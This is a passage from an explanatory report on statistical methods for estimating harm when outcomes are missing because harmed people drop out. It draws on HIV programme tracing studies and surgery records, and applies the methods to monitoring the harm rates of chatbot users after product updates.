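When researchers compare two treatments, or a provider compares two versions of a model, both groups have missing outcomes, and the uncertainty from each adds to the uncertainty about the difference. If a quarter of the outcomes in each group are missing, the worst-case bounds on the difference are 50 percentage points apart.

Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2026) narrow these bounds in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* by assuming that only some people leave for reasons related to the outcome. The parameters include the share of missing people who left for such reasons and how much higher or lower their risk is. In the worked example, if half the leavers had left for unrelated reasons and fared like stayers, the upper bound would fall from 24% to 13%.

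They show the effect of each assumption in an invented trial where 21% of outcomes are missing and the treatment truly raises risk by 17 points. The worst-case bounds on that increase are −7 and 35 points. Assuming that people who left for related reasons fare no better than those who stayed raises the lower bound to about zero. Assuming also that they make up at most 80% of the people with missing outcomes narrows the bounds to 3 and 29. If instead their risk is between a third and three times that of the people who stayed, keeping the 80% limit, the bounds are 6 and 26.

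The assumption that leavers fare no better than stayers may not hold. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that patients may skip appointments because they feel well. The assumption would also be false for the companion chatbot described earlier, whose dependent users stay.

The study applied the method to insurance records of 11,618 older Americans with schizophrenia who were taking antipsychotic drugs, some of which may raise the risk of diabetes. More than a fifth of the outcomes were missing for every drug. Under the usual assumption that the gaps were unrelated to diabetes, patients on haloperidol had a diabetes risk 11.8 percentage points lower than patients on other antipsychotics. The worst-case bounds on that difference ran from 36 points lower to 24 points higher.

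The tipping points were more informative. Even if all the missing haloperidol patients and none of the missing comparison patients had left for related reasons, those who left would need 10.7 times the diabetes risk of those who stayed to explain away the haloperidol result. The ratio was 4.0 for aripiprazole and 1.7 for quetiapine, yet the quetiapine result was statistically significant and the aripiprazole result was not. A narrow confidence interval therefore doesn't indicate whether a result would survive informative censoring. The tipping points are estimates, for which the researchers gave no margin of error, and they hold only if no unrecorded difference between patients affected both the choice of drug and the outcome.

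Even when a treatment's average effect is uncertain, it may clearly help some kinds of patient. Wang, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis*, calculate bounds for each type of patient separately. Their lower bound on survival assumes that patients die as soon as they drop out, and their upper bound assumes that they live for some maximum average time afterwards. For each treatment,

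width of the bounds = share who drop out × maximum average survival after dropping out

If 40% of patients drop out and live at most five more months on average, the bounds on average survival are two months apart.

In one simulation, the true average effect was 24.1. Two methods that assumed uninformative censoring both gave about 27.4, with 95% intervals that excluded the true value. The bounds, from about 19 to 34, were much wider but contained the true value.

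The researchers also reanalysed a lung-cancer trial of 170 patients and reported that some groups benefited from the drug gefitinib even under cautious assumptions. But one of their analyses searched for the groups with the most favourable bounds and allowed groups as small as two patients, so some of the apparent benefits could be due to chance.

### Trimming the results of a ChatGPT trial

Participants also drop out of experiments on AI use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 to abstain for two weeks and 319, the control group, to abstain for one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 standard deviations. But 85.9% of the two-week group (263 people) completed the final survey of the two-week study,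 compared with 74.3% of the control group (237 people). Payment may partly explain this difference, since the bonus for abstaining was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day.

*Lee bounds*, named after the economist David Lee, deal with uneven drop-out by trimming the group that kept more people. They estimate the effect only for people who would have finished whichever group they were in, whom *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) calls the always-takers. The method requires *monotonicity*, meaning that being in one group rather than the other can't make some people more likely to finish and others less likely. In this trial, that means assuming that anyone who would finish after one day of abstaining would also finish after two weeks.

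If so, the 263 finishers in the two-week group include some who would have dropped out of the control group. Their share is

(85.9% − 74.3%) ÷ 85.9% = 13.6%

or about 36 people. Nobody knows which 36, so the analyst tries both extremes. Removing the 36 loneliest people gives the largest possible benefit from abstaining, and removing the 36 least lonely gives the smallest. The analyst compares the remaining 227 with the control group each time.

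A rough calculation suggests that trimming would leave even the direction of the effect uncertain. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing 13.6% of people from one end moves the average of the rest by about 0.25 standard deviations, so the bounds would run from a reduction of 0.35 to an increase of 0.15. Adjusting for how lonely each person was at the start would narrow the bounds, perhaps by a lot if loneliness changed little in two weeks.

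Zhao and colleagues instead assumed that answers were missing at random. Their main analysis used every answer participants gave, including those from people who later dropped out. As a check, they used inverse-probability weighting and got similar results. But weighting relies on the same assumption, so the agreement doesn't test it.

Monotonicity may also fail in this trial. The larger bonus may have kept some people in the two-week group, while others may have quit because two weeks without AI was too hard. In *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, Okamoto (2023) notes that researchers sometimes can't tell whether monotonicity holds and that many find the bounds too wide to be useful. He proposes a weaker version of the assumption and narrows the bounds by restricting the shape of the outcomes.

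*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, reported Lee bounds. On one task, trimming 23.7% of the control group gave bounds of −7.01 and −3.34 around an estimated effect on the score of −4.96, so the conclusion that scores fell still holds. On another task, trimming 29.3% gave bounds of −1.58 and +1.90 around an estimate of +0.77, so the effect could have been negative or positive.

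Lee bounds have a more basic limitation for monitoring harm. If a provider used them to compare two versions of a chatbot, the result would describe only people who would stay whichever version they got. It would leave out users whom one version drives away, and they may be the ones it harms most.

### Incidents that nobody reports

AI incident databases have a different kind of missing data, because many incidents are never reported to them. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose using Manski bounds to study whether more automated systems cause more harm. The bounds would widen as the assumed share of unreported incidents grows. They leave the empirical work to future research.

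Suppose a database contains 60 incidents from highly automated systems and 20 from the same number of less automated ones, a ratio of 3. If up to half the incidents in either group went unreported, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6. If up to two-thirds went unreported, the two groups could have had the same number of incidents.

A chatbot provider knows how many people left, which limits how many harms could be missing, but an incident database has no such limit. Srivastava and Sah note that researchers would also need to know how many systems are in use to turn incident counts into rates.

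### Are the bounds too wide and the parameters arbitrary?

A range of 1.5% to 24% is little help in deciding whether to withdraw a product. Narrowing it means choosing a ratio that the records can't confirm, and a provider that wants good news can choose a low one. Reporting only the observed 1.9% doesn't avoid these problems, because that figure assumes a ratio of 1.

One option is to ask people who know the subject for a plausible range, preferably before they see the results. Wang and colleagues used a simulation to test what happens when the range is too narrow. The bounds contained the true effect 59% of the time when the assumed maximum survival after drop-out was half its true value, 83% of the time when it was 80% of the true value, and always when it was at or above the true value. They recommend choosing a plausible maximum rather than a best guess.

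Outside data can also supply the number, as the tracing studies did for the HIV programmes. But the predictions were imprecise. For the programme whose estimated mortality rose from 1.3% to 11.6% after correction, the interval around the higher figure was 4.9% to 20.0%. Egger and colleagues warn against using the predictions beyond the first year of treatment, because patients' reasons for leaving change.

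AI providers have nothing comparable to borrow. The nearest substitute might be the study of refused requests, which implied retention ratios between 0.49 and 0.76. In the worked example, those ratios would give a harm rate between 2.5% and 3.9%, while the true rate is 5%. There is no good reason to expect people to react to an injury as they do to a refusal.

Rubinstein and colleagues suggest a benchmark that needs no outside data. The analyst uses recorded traits to predict the harm rate among leavers, then divides it by the rate among stayers. The result is the gap that recorded differences between the two groups would produce, which may help the analyst judge how large a gap unrecorded differences could produce. They offer the benchmark only as a rough guide, and it can be badly wrong when harm itself makes people leave. In the earlier example of a classifier that looked for signs of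 distress, the benchmark would be 1.7, but the true ratio was 8.

Reporting the tipping point avoids choosing a ratio, but readers still have to decide whether the tipping point is plausible. Few people would expect leavers to have 10.7 times the diabetes risk of similar patients who stayed. The provider's tipping point of 3.4 is harder to dismiss. The ratio at the two Kenyan clinics was 9.1, though some of the reasons for that gap don't apply to chatbot users. The provider shouldn't claim that the harm rate is below 3% unless it can explain why its own ratio would be much lower than that, or contacts some of the leavers to find out.

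## How can a sample of those who left correct the figure?

*Double sampling* collects new data, unlike the weights and bounds described so far, which rely on the provider's existing records. The provider draws a random sample of leavers, finds out what happened to them, and weights them to stand for all leavers, as the Zambian HIV study did with its lost patients. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, trace the design to a 1938 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman and to Hansen and Hurwitz, who in 1946 proposed mailing everyone a cheap questionnaire and then interviewing a random sample of the people who hadn't replied.

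### From 200 interviews to a harm rate

In the worked example, before the update, the provider could proceed in four steps:

1. It lists all 2,250 leavers, including those who closed their accounts.
2. It picks 200 of them at random, so every leaver has the same known chance of selection, 200 ÷ 2,250, or 8.9%.
3. It finds out whether each of the 200 was harmed within 90 days of joining, using a route that doesn't depend on the product, such as a telephone interview.
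4. It counts each of them as 2,250 ÷ 200, or 11.25 people.

Suppose the provider reaches all 200 and learns that 31 were harmed. Those 31 represent 31 × 11.25, or about 349, harmed leavers. Adding the 150 harms recorded among stayers gives 499 in 10,000, or 5.0%, which matches the true rate.

The general formula also allows some leavers a higher chance of selection than others:

harm rate = (H + Σ yᵢ ÷ πᵢ) ÷ N

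Here H is the number of harms recorded among stayers and N is the number of people who joined. For each sampled leaver i, yᵢ is 1 if the person was harmed and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the person's chance of selection. This is inverse-probability weighting again, but the provider now knows each person's chance exactly because it set the chances.

The estimate still varies with the luck of the draw. If p is the share of sampled leavers who were harmed, n the number sampled and M the number of leavers, then

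variance = (share who leave)² × p(1 − p) ÷ n × (1 − n ÷ M)

The last factor is zero when the provider contacts every leaver. In the example, the variance is 0.225² × 0.155 × 0.845 ÷ 200 × 0.911, or about 0.00003. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.55 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 3.9% to 6.1%. The whole interval is above the 3% safety limit from the previous section.

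This interval describes these 10,000 people. A provider that wants to generalise to similar users can use the variance formula that Coppock and colleagues use, which drops the last factor and adds the chance variation in who joins and who stays. It gives nearly the same interval, 3.8% to 6.1%. About 95% of the variance comes from having sampled only 200 leavers, so more data on stayers would hardly narrow the interval.

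A second sample after the update would also detect the rise in harm that the dashboard missed. The provider would expect to find about 67 harmed users in a sample of 200 of the 2,700 leavers. Its estimate of the harm rate among all users would be 10.0%, with an interval of about 8.3% to 11.7%.

### What the sample has to satisfy

*Double sampling for informatively missing data* (Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) sets out the assumptions that double sampling requires in studies that use health records. Its example compares two kinds of weight-loss surgery, where patients may leave the health plan before anyone records their weight three years after surgery. Double sampling requires no assumption about why those patients left, but it does require assumptions about which of them the researchers later find.

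One assumption is that, among leavers with the same recorded traits, ending up in the final sample is unrelated to the outcome. Random selection meets only part of this assumption, because the people selected must also respond. Levis and colleagues argue that the second contact should use a different method from the first. Researchers who use the same method twice can hardly claim that it missed people for reasons related to the outcome the first time but not the second. A chatbot company that notified former users through its app would have this problem, since people who quit in distress may have deleted the app. Reading existing medical records avoids the problem because patients don't have to respond.

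The other assumption is that every type of leaver has some chance of being selected. In the earlier classifier example, 305 of the 2,250 leavers showed signs of distress. A provider that traced all 305 and nobody else would find 210 harmed people. It would miss another 140 among the 1,945 leavers without signs, and if it assumed all 1,945 were unharmed, it would put the harm rate at 3.6%.

Levis and colleagues tested double sampling on 13,514 surgery patients whose weights were all on record. They hid 28% of the outcomes in a way that depended on patients' weight change, then revealed a random sample of 500, 1,000 or 1,500 of the hidden ones. Methods that assumed the data were missing at random appeared biased, while double sampling gave estimates close to the answer from the full data. Since every sampled outcome was available, the test doesn't show how well the method works when people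 refuse to answer.

Analysts can also use a sample of leavers to test whether the data were missing at random, which they can never do with the original records alone. In simulations by Levis and colleagues, running that test first and using the simpler method if the data passed tended to produce confidence intervals that were too narrow, because the intervals didn't account for the chance that the test had led to the wrong method.

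### When part of the sample stays missing

The tracers in Zambia learned what had happened to only three-quarters of their sample, and a chatbot company might reach a smaller share. Suppose the company reaches 120 of the 200 and finds that 19 were harmed. It could assume that the other 80 resemble the 120, which would give a harm rate of 5.1%. But people who don't answer may differ from those who do, so this assumption has the same flaw as assuming that users who left resemble those who stayed, though it covers fewer people.

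Coppock and colleagues combine the sample with worst-case bounds. If none of the 80 was harmed, the harm rate among leavers is 19 ÷ 200, or 9.5%. If all of them were, it is 99 ÷ 200, or 49.5%. The bounds on the overall rate are therefore

1.5% + 0.225 × 9.5% = 3.6%

1.5% + 0.225 × 49.5% = 12.6%

compared with 1.5% and 24% when the provider contacts nobody. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to about 2.9% to 13.9%, so the provider can no longer be confident that it has broken the 3% limit.

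The distance between the bounds equals the share of users who left times the share of the sample that the provider failed to reach. Here that is 22.5% × 40%, or 9 percentage points. A larger sample with the same response rate would reduce the sampling error but leave the 9 points unchanged.

A provider can narrow the range by assuming that only some of the missing people differ from the people it reached. If three-quarters of the 80 resemble those it reached and nothing is known about the rest, the bounds are 4.7% and 7.0%. Coppock and colleagues suggest varying this fraction to find another kind of tipping point, where the conclusion changes.

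They tried the method in an experiment on 1,980 people, who read an article describing American voters either as sharply divided or as seeking common ground. Ten days later, 536 of them did not complete a survey on how polarised they thought voters were. The worst-case bounds on the effect of the first article compared with the second ran from −1.54 to 1.71, on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers then picked 100 of the 536 at random and offered them $4 instead of the original $1. Seventy-two answered, which narrowed the bounds to −0.34 and 0.57. The researchers still couldn't tell whether the article had an effect, but they could rule out a large one.

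A further assumption, which Coppock and colleagues call *outcome stability*, is that a person's answer does not depend on the round in which they give it. The higher payment could change the answer, as could a different way of asking or a long delay. The assumption therefore conflicts somewhat with the advice to change the method of contact. A provider could reduce the conflict by keeping the same definition of harm when it changes how it reaches people, and by asking about events that people are likely to report consistently, such as a hospital admission.

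### Choosing whom to trace

Choosing patients partly by their profile, meaning what the clinic knew about them when they dropped out, can make better use of a limited budget than a simple random sample. Statisticians working on PEPFAR, a US programme that funds HIV treatment abroad, developed designs that do this, described in *Choosing profile double-sampling designs for survival estimation with application to PEPFAR evaluation* (An, Frangakis and Yiannoutsos, 2014). *Deductive semiparametric estimation in Double-Sampling Designs with application to PEPFAR* (Qian, Frangakis and Yiannoutsos, 2019) reports that an earlier study found such designs can save more than 35% of the resources that a simple random sample requires.

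The saving comes from interviewing more people in groups that are large or whose outcomes are hard to predict. For a yes-or-no harm, the best number of interviews in each group is proportional to

number of leavers in the group × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the group's expected harm rate. The classifier example shows how this works with 200 interviews:

| | Signs of distress | No signs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
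| Leavers | 305 | 1,945 | 2,250 |
| Harmed leavers, unrecorded | 210 | 140 | 350 |
| Interviews | 44 | 156 | 200 |
| Harms the provider would expect to find | 30 | 11 | 41 |
| People each interview represents | 6.9 | 12.5 | |
| **Estimated harmed leavers** | **208** | **137** | **345** |

The estimated harm rate is again about 5.0%, but the margin of error falls from 1.1 to 0.85 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 306 interviews to get the same margin. The provider has to guess the harm rates in advance. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the weights depend only on the actual chances of selection.

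The weights are essential, however. Without them, the provider would treat the 41 harms in 200 interviews as a rate of 20.5% among all leavers and estimate an overall rate of 6.1%.

Leaving out the weights distorted the results far more in data that Qian and colleagues analysed from Morogoro, Tanzania. Of 1,773 adults with HIV, 673 had dropped out, and the programme had traced 91 of them. Pooling those 91 with the patients still in care, without weights, gave a two-year mortality of 10.5%. Weighting the 91 to represent all 673 raised it to 19.0% with one method and 19.6% with another.

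Recent dropouts are easier to find, so tracing only them costs less. To test the effect, Qian and colleagues discarded the results for everyone who had dropped out more than a year earlier, which left 33 traced patients. Estimated two-year mortality rose from 19.0% to 26.7%, with an interval of 24.6% to 28.8% that excluded the original estimate. They explain that recent dropouts provide little information about longer-term survival, so the model has to extrapolate. The estimate from a different method rose much less, from 19.6% to 21.1%.

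Planning the sample in advance also means fewer assumptions. *Comparison of Methods to Correct Survival Estimates and Survival Regression Analysis* makes this point about an HIV programme in Malawi, where researchers reused tracing data not collected for weighting. Estimated survival among men was 84% before correction and between 77% and 82% afterwards, depending on the method. A sample drawn for weighting is representative by design, so its main source of error is chance.

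### Getting more from each interview

The usual analysis of traced patients weights each known outcome and ignores most of what the clinic recorded before the patient disappeared. *Targeted maximum likelihood estimation for longitudinal two-stage designs with outcome subsampling* (Landsiedel, Petersen and van der Laan, 2026) uses that history to predict the outcomes of patients who were not traced. A chatbot company could do the same with complaints or earlier warning signs, if it still had them.

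One of their two methods keeps the weights but estimates them from the data, even when the researchers already know them. This corrects for an unlucky draw. Suppose a simple random sample of 200 leavers includes 35 with signs of distress, when about 27 were expected. With a weight of 11.25 each, they would represent 394 people, but the provider knows that only 305 leavers showed such signs. Lowering their weight to 8.7 corrects the imbalance. In simulations, estimating the weights and then fine-tuning them cut the variance by up to 36% compared with using the known weights.

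Their other method doesn't use inverse weights. Its estimates had up to 73% less variance than those from the usual analysis, and reductions of 30% to 50% were common. Halving the variance improves precision about as much as doubling the number of interviews.

These gains come from simulations with 500 to 3,000 people, and the new methods can understate the margin of error. When the researchers used flexible prediction models and calculated the margin of error in the standard way, some of the 95% intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time. Fitting the models on one part of the data and calculating the margin of error on another raised this to about 95%. A provider that used the new methods without this step could be much too confident in its harm rate.

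### A check against complete death records

Researchers can rarely compare a corrected figure with the truth, but a study at a clinic in Kampala, Uganda, came close. *Comparison of Methods for Correction of Mortality Estimates for Loss to Follow-Up* (Kiragga, Castelnuovo and colleagues, 2013) compared 5,633 patients in routine HIV care with 559 whom the same clinic followed closely for research. When a research patient missed a visit, staff telephoned after two weeks and went to the patient's home if they couldn't reach anyone. They lost contact with only 20 of the 559.

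| Estimated mortality after | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine patients, uncorrected | 5.6% | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| Routine patients, weighted using traced patients | 11.2% | 15.8% | 18.5% |
| Routine patients, corrected with the nomogram | 11.9% | | |
| **Closely followed patients** | **15.6%** | **17.5%** | **19.0%** |

Double sampling removed more than half of the error in the first year and nearly all of it by the third. The nomogram, the printed chart by Egger and colleagues, covers only the first year. It did about as well as double sampling in that year, without using any tracing results from the clinic.

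The close match at three years is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tracing did not follow the design. The clinic had lost 806 routine patients, and staff looked for the 406 who had left contact details. They learned what had happened to 176, of whom 107 had died. Kiragga and colleagues weighted these 176 to represent all 806, which assumes that the rest had died at the same rate. Among the 406, the share who had died could be anywhere from 26% to 83%, depending on how many of the other 230 had died.

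The closely followed patients were also more likely to have advanced disease (89%, compared with 71% of routine patients) and had generally started treatment earlier. When Kiragga and colleagues included only routine patients with advanced disease, the three-year estimate rose to 21.0%. When they included only routine patients who started treatment in the same period as the closely followed patients, it fell to 11.3%. They call the differences in the second comparison very slight, but 11.3% is well below the 19.0% benchmark. This may be partly because staff were less likely to find patients who had started treatment early.

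The study is good evidence that the uncorrected figures were far too low and that tracing moves them in the right direction. It doesn't show that the corrected figures are accurate to within a few points.

### A plan for a chatbot company

To use double sampling, a chatbot company would first need a way to reach people after they leave. HIV clinics in western Kenya record where to find each patient as part of standard care, according to *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts*. A chatbot company could ask at sign-up for a phone number and permission to call about the user's wellbeing, even if they stop using the product.

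Asking all 10,000 new users would mean collecting a lot of personal data for 200 interviews. The company could instead choose about 900 new users at random and ask only them. If they left at the usual rate, about 200 of them would leave. Levis and colleagues list choosing the sample before the study begins as one of the designs that satisfy their assumptions, provided that the follow-up succeeds. Some people would refuse, and the company would have to treat refusers who later left as missing. If a third of the leavers in the sample had refused, the worst-case bounds would be 7.5 percentage points apart even if the company reached everyone else.

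Interviews should take place soon after day 90, so that each one covers the same period and people still remember it. The company would also need a rule for when an inactive user counts as a leaver. The rule needn't be perfect, because an interviewer who finds that a supposed leaver still uses the product through another account can correct the record.

Interviewing people who deleted their accounts raises a privacy problem, because they have good reason to expect that the company won't telephone two months later. The company could ask on the deletion page whether it may keep a contact number for one interview, and delete the number afterwards. If the person declines, it should keep only an anonymous count. These missing interviews widen the bounds. If 450 of the 2,250 leavers deleted their accounts and declined, the bounds would be at least 4.5 points apart, however many other leavers the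 company interviewed. The company should accept this uncertainty out of respect for their choice, and report it openly.

Interviewers could first ask about health, money, work and relationships over the 90 days, and should leave questions about harm from the chatbot until later. They should ask some stayers the same questions, because interviews may pick up harms that logs miss, and the company would otherwise be comparing interviews with leavers to logs of stayers. Levis and colleagues suggest a similar check for errors of memory. A random sample of 200 stayers would include only about four with a recorded harm, so the company should oversample stayers with recorded harms and weight the results accordingly.

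An outside organisation should draw the sample and conduct the interviews. The company has an interest in finding little harm, and former users may not speak frankly to a company they are angry with. Interviewers shouldn't know who had shown signs of distress, and they need a procedure for helping anyone in crisis. The company should also publish its definition of harm and its counting rules beforehand. Merck's changing death counts would have been easier to spot if it had done this.

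Some users who left will have died or become too ill to answer. Tracers in the HIV studies could ask relatives, but a call from a chatbot company could reveal private conversations the family knew nothing about. The company could ask users at sign-up to name someone it may contact, or for permission to check a death register. If it has neither, it should count these people as missing, not as unharmed.

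The cost of extra precision rises quickly. If each completed interview costs $50, a made-up figure, and the company reaches everyone it selects, the worked example gives:

| Interviews | Total cost | Margin of error, in percentage points | Cost of each 0.1-point reduction since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2,500 | 2.2 | |
| 100 | $5,000 | 1.6 | $370 |
| 200 | $10,000 | 1.1 | $1,000 |
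| 400 | $20,000 | 0.7 | $2,800 |
| 800 | $40,000 | 0.5 | $7,400 |

When many people don't answer, the money is better spent on trying again to reach them than on a larger sample. If 80 of the 200 still haven't answered, each one interviewers reach narrows the worst-case bounds by about 0.11 points.

Double sampling is much less useful for rare harms. If none of 200 sampled leavers had suffered a particular injury, the company could be 95% confident only that no more than about 1.5% of all leavers had, or about 34 of the 2,250. To lower that limit to 0.1%, a company with many more users would have to interview about 3,000 leavers and find no cases.

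## Can continuous monitoring raise an alarm when outcomes are missing?

Interviews with former users take months, but a provider also wants to know within weeks whether an update has made its product more harmful. It therefore checks its figures repeatedly as new outcomes arrive. Statisticians have good methods for repeated checking, but most of these methods assume that no outcomes are missing, or that the missing ones resemble the observed ones.

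### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has that chance every time someone runs it on new data. If a provider tested each week's new users separately for a year and nothing was wrong, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing all the data collected so far makes this chance grow more slowly, because each check shares most of its data with the one before, but it keeps growing for as long as the checks continue.

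Musta and Patilea (2026), in *Anytime-valid inference for conditional hazard and survival functions with streaming data*, simulated streams of a million records each to measure the error from repeated looks at the data. They drew a band around an estimated risk curve, wide enough that a single look would miss part of the true curve only 5% of the time. When they looked 40 times as the data accumulated, the band missed part of the true curve at least once in 45% to 56% of the streams, depending on the set-up.

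### A running total and a running interval

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, dates from a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. It adds up the harms beyond an allowance and never drops below zero:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the number of harms recorded in week t, and k is an allowance set between an acceptable weekly count and an unacceptable one. The alarm goes off when S(t) exceeds a limit h.

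Suppose the 90-day outcomes of 1,000 users come due each week. Before the update in the worked example, the provider would record about 15 harms a week, so it might set k at 20 and h at 25. In a normal week the total stays at or near zero. If recorded harms doubled to 30 a week, the total would climb by 10 a week and the alarm would go off in the third week. But after the update, real harm doubles while recorded harms fall to 10 a week because most of the harmed users leave, so the total would stay near zero.

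A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection. Analysts usually set the limit to achieve a chosen average time between false alarms, since a chart that runs forever will eventually raise one.

A *confidence sequence* makes a stronger promise. It is a running interval that keeps its stated error rate however often anyone checks it. Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, use a simple version. For a single group, after n outcomes, it is

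recorded harm rate ± √( ln(2n(n + 1) ÷ α) ÷ 2n )

where α is the permitted chance of ever being wrong, say 5%. The formula allows the nth check an error of α ÷ n(n + 1). Those allowances add up to exactly α over an endless series of checks, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 and so on add up to 1.

The drawback is a wider interval. With 7,750 stayers, the margin is 3.7 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 for an ordinary interval. A provider using this version would need about 120,000 stayers to conclude that a recorded rate of 1.9% was below a 3% limit. This version is especially wide for rare harms, and tighter versions exist.

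In the worked example, that conclusion would be wrong, because the true rate is 5%. The guarantee applies only to the harm rate among people whose outcomes arrive. It limits errors from chance and from checking the data repeatedly, but not errors that arise because harmed people are the ones whose outcomes are missing.

### Monitors that need every outcome

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats monitoring as a betting game. For each new case, the monitor measures how far a model's prediction was from the actual outcome and ranks that error against earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets, at fair odds, that the ranks will be unusually high or unusually low. As long as nothing has changed, the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, so a monitor that raises an alarm at $100 has at most a 1%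 chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Earlier monitors of this kind also raised alarms about harmless changes, such as a hospital starting to see younger patients. WATCH reweights earlier cases to match the new mix, and it raises an alarm only if that adjustment fails or if the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. In tests on three datasets where the researchers had changed the link between inputs and outcomes, WATCH detected the change after 116 to 190 cases on average, while a method that tracked the model's error rate directly took 537 to 803. The older betting method was just as fast, so the benefit of the new weights is fewer needless alarms.

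WATCH assumes that every case comes with its outcome, but a chatbot provider could give it outcomes only for the users who stayed. Because its bets can go in either direction, WATCH could in principle raise an alarm when recorded harm fell from 1.9% to 1.4%. The provider would probably take that alarm as good news, but it wouldn't show whether the product had become safer or had driven away the people it harmed.

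Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. Under their proposal, hospitals would first test for changes in the patients or in how their traits relate to outcomes. If something has changed, hospitals would test whether the model's performance has dropped by more than a tolerable amount, then search for the patients most affected. The argument covers only predictive models and leaves language models for later work.

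An explicit error rate is better than an impression from a dashboard, but it doesn't help with informative censoring. In the worked example, the observed harm rate falls by 2.7 standard errors, so a valid test of the stayers' outcomes would find a statistically significant improvement.

Dolin and colleagues discuss missing outcomes at length, but as a problem of cost and delay. One of their remedies is to substitute an earlier event, such as readmission to hospital within 30 days instead of 90. If a provider learned from stayers how well the substitute predicts harm, the substitute could mislead it about leavers. Another remedy is to choose which cases are most worth the expense of finding the true outcome. This is more promising, because a provider that spent the money on a random selection of leavers would be doing double sampling.

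They also criticise betting methods like the one behind WATCH, partly because such methods don't show what kind of change has occurred. WATCH partly addresses this by running another monitor on the inputs alone. The dispute doesn't cover outcomes that are missing because of harm.

### Identical audits, opposite results

Behera and Payal start with the decision whether to approve an update to an AI agent, before any outcomes exist. Suppose a hospital tests a rule that gives on-call doctors a temporary pass to export records, and the tests find no violations. In one case, the system cancels every pass before the next shift. In another, a separate program keeps renewing some passes, and a later change sends more records from a small group of patients through them. The test results are the same in both cases because the tests cover neither situation.

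Their theorem applies the two-world argument to such audits. Let p be the chance that an audit rule approves the update, q the chance that it blocks it, and r the chance that it declines to decide. These chances are the same in the safe world and the harmful one, because the rule uses only the audit record. Approving is an error in the harmful world, and blocking is an error in the safe world. Since p + q = 1 − r,

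the larger of the two error rates ≥ (1 − r) ÷ 2

In at least one of the worlds, therefore, a rule that always decides must be wrong at least half the time, and a rule that declines to decide 20% of the time must be wrong at least 40% of the time. Behera and Payal say they are applying a standard argument, not introducing a new principle.

They then built 272 pairs of simulated deployments, each with one safe and one harmful deployment whose audit records were identical through 50 rounds of updates. In 100 pairs the agent changed who could use a route through a system, in another 100 it replaced a schedule, and in 72 it changed how groups shared a server. Nine audit rules each made the same decisions for both deployments in every pair. The pairs were designed to produce that result, so it confirms only that the audit records contained no hints about which deployment was harmful. It doesn't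 show how often real audits face such pairs.

To tell the worlds apart, Behera and Payal's monitor collects new outcomes after the update and calculates a confidence sequence for each group of users. It gives one of four verdicts, using a harm threshold of 15%:

- *Deploy* means that the upper limit for every group is at or below the threshold.
- *Hold* means that the lower limit for at least one group is above it.
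- *Cannot determine* means that the intervals are still too wide for either verdict.
- *Unsupported* means that someone has declared the data collection biased or the population changed.

On the 272 pairs, the monitor held 63% of the harmful updates after 1,000 observations but hadn't yet approved any of the safe ones. By 5,000 it had reached the right verdict on every update. (A verdict counted as right if at least 16 of 20 simulated runs agreed with the truth.)

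Harder cases took much longer. The researchers tested 18 settings, varying how far the harm rate was from the threshold (2.5, 5 or 10 percentage points), how common the affected group was (2%, 10% or 50% of users), and whether all the outcomes or only half were available. The monitor reliably separated safe from harmful updates within 20,000 observations in only four settings. A tighter confidence sequence did so in nine. An ordinary interval did so in 12, but its error rate doesn't hold under repeated checks.

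The formula shows why. With two groups, the interval becomes narrow enough for a verdict after roughly these numbers of observations:

| Distance from the threshold | Outcomes needed from the group | Users needed if the group is 10% of users | Users needed if half the outcomes are also missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 900 | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| 5 points | 4,200 | 42,000 | 84,000 |
| 2.5 points | 19,300 | 193,000 | 386,000 |

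Halving the distance takmore than four times as many outcomes. Losing half the outcomes only doubles the wait in this experiment, because the losses were unrelated to harm. Behera and Payal state this assumption and say the monitor can't detect when the assumption fails.

When the monitor fails, it can reach the wrong verdict rather than a late one. Suppose the true harm rate in a group is 20%, and 70% of the harmed and 20% of the unharmed leave, as in the worked example. The recorded rate is then 8.6%. The monitor would find this group safe after about 2,400 recorded outcomes, fewer than the 4,200 it would need to reach the right verdict with complete data. The "unsupported" verdict would prevent this only if someone already knew about the problem and declared it.

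### Methods built for censored or delayed outcomes

Musta and Patilea designed their method for incomplete records. It gives a band around the risk curve that stays valid along the whole curve and each time the data are analyzed. In their main simulations, the band they recommend missed part of the true curve in at most 0.4% of data streams, well under the 5% allowed. That band was 1.6 to 2.1 times as wide as one designed for a single analysis.

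For ordinary drop-out, though, the method assumes that the time of harm and the time of leaving are unrelated among people with the same recorded traits. Musta and Patilea call this kind of assumption generally untestable. The method also adds each person's record only after that person's follow-up has ended. The paper presenting the method describes monitoring by calendar date, while people's records are still changing, as an open problem.

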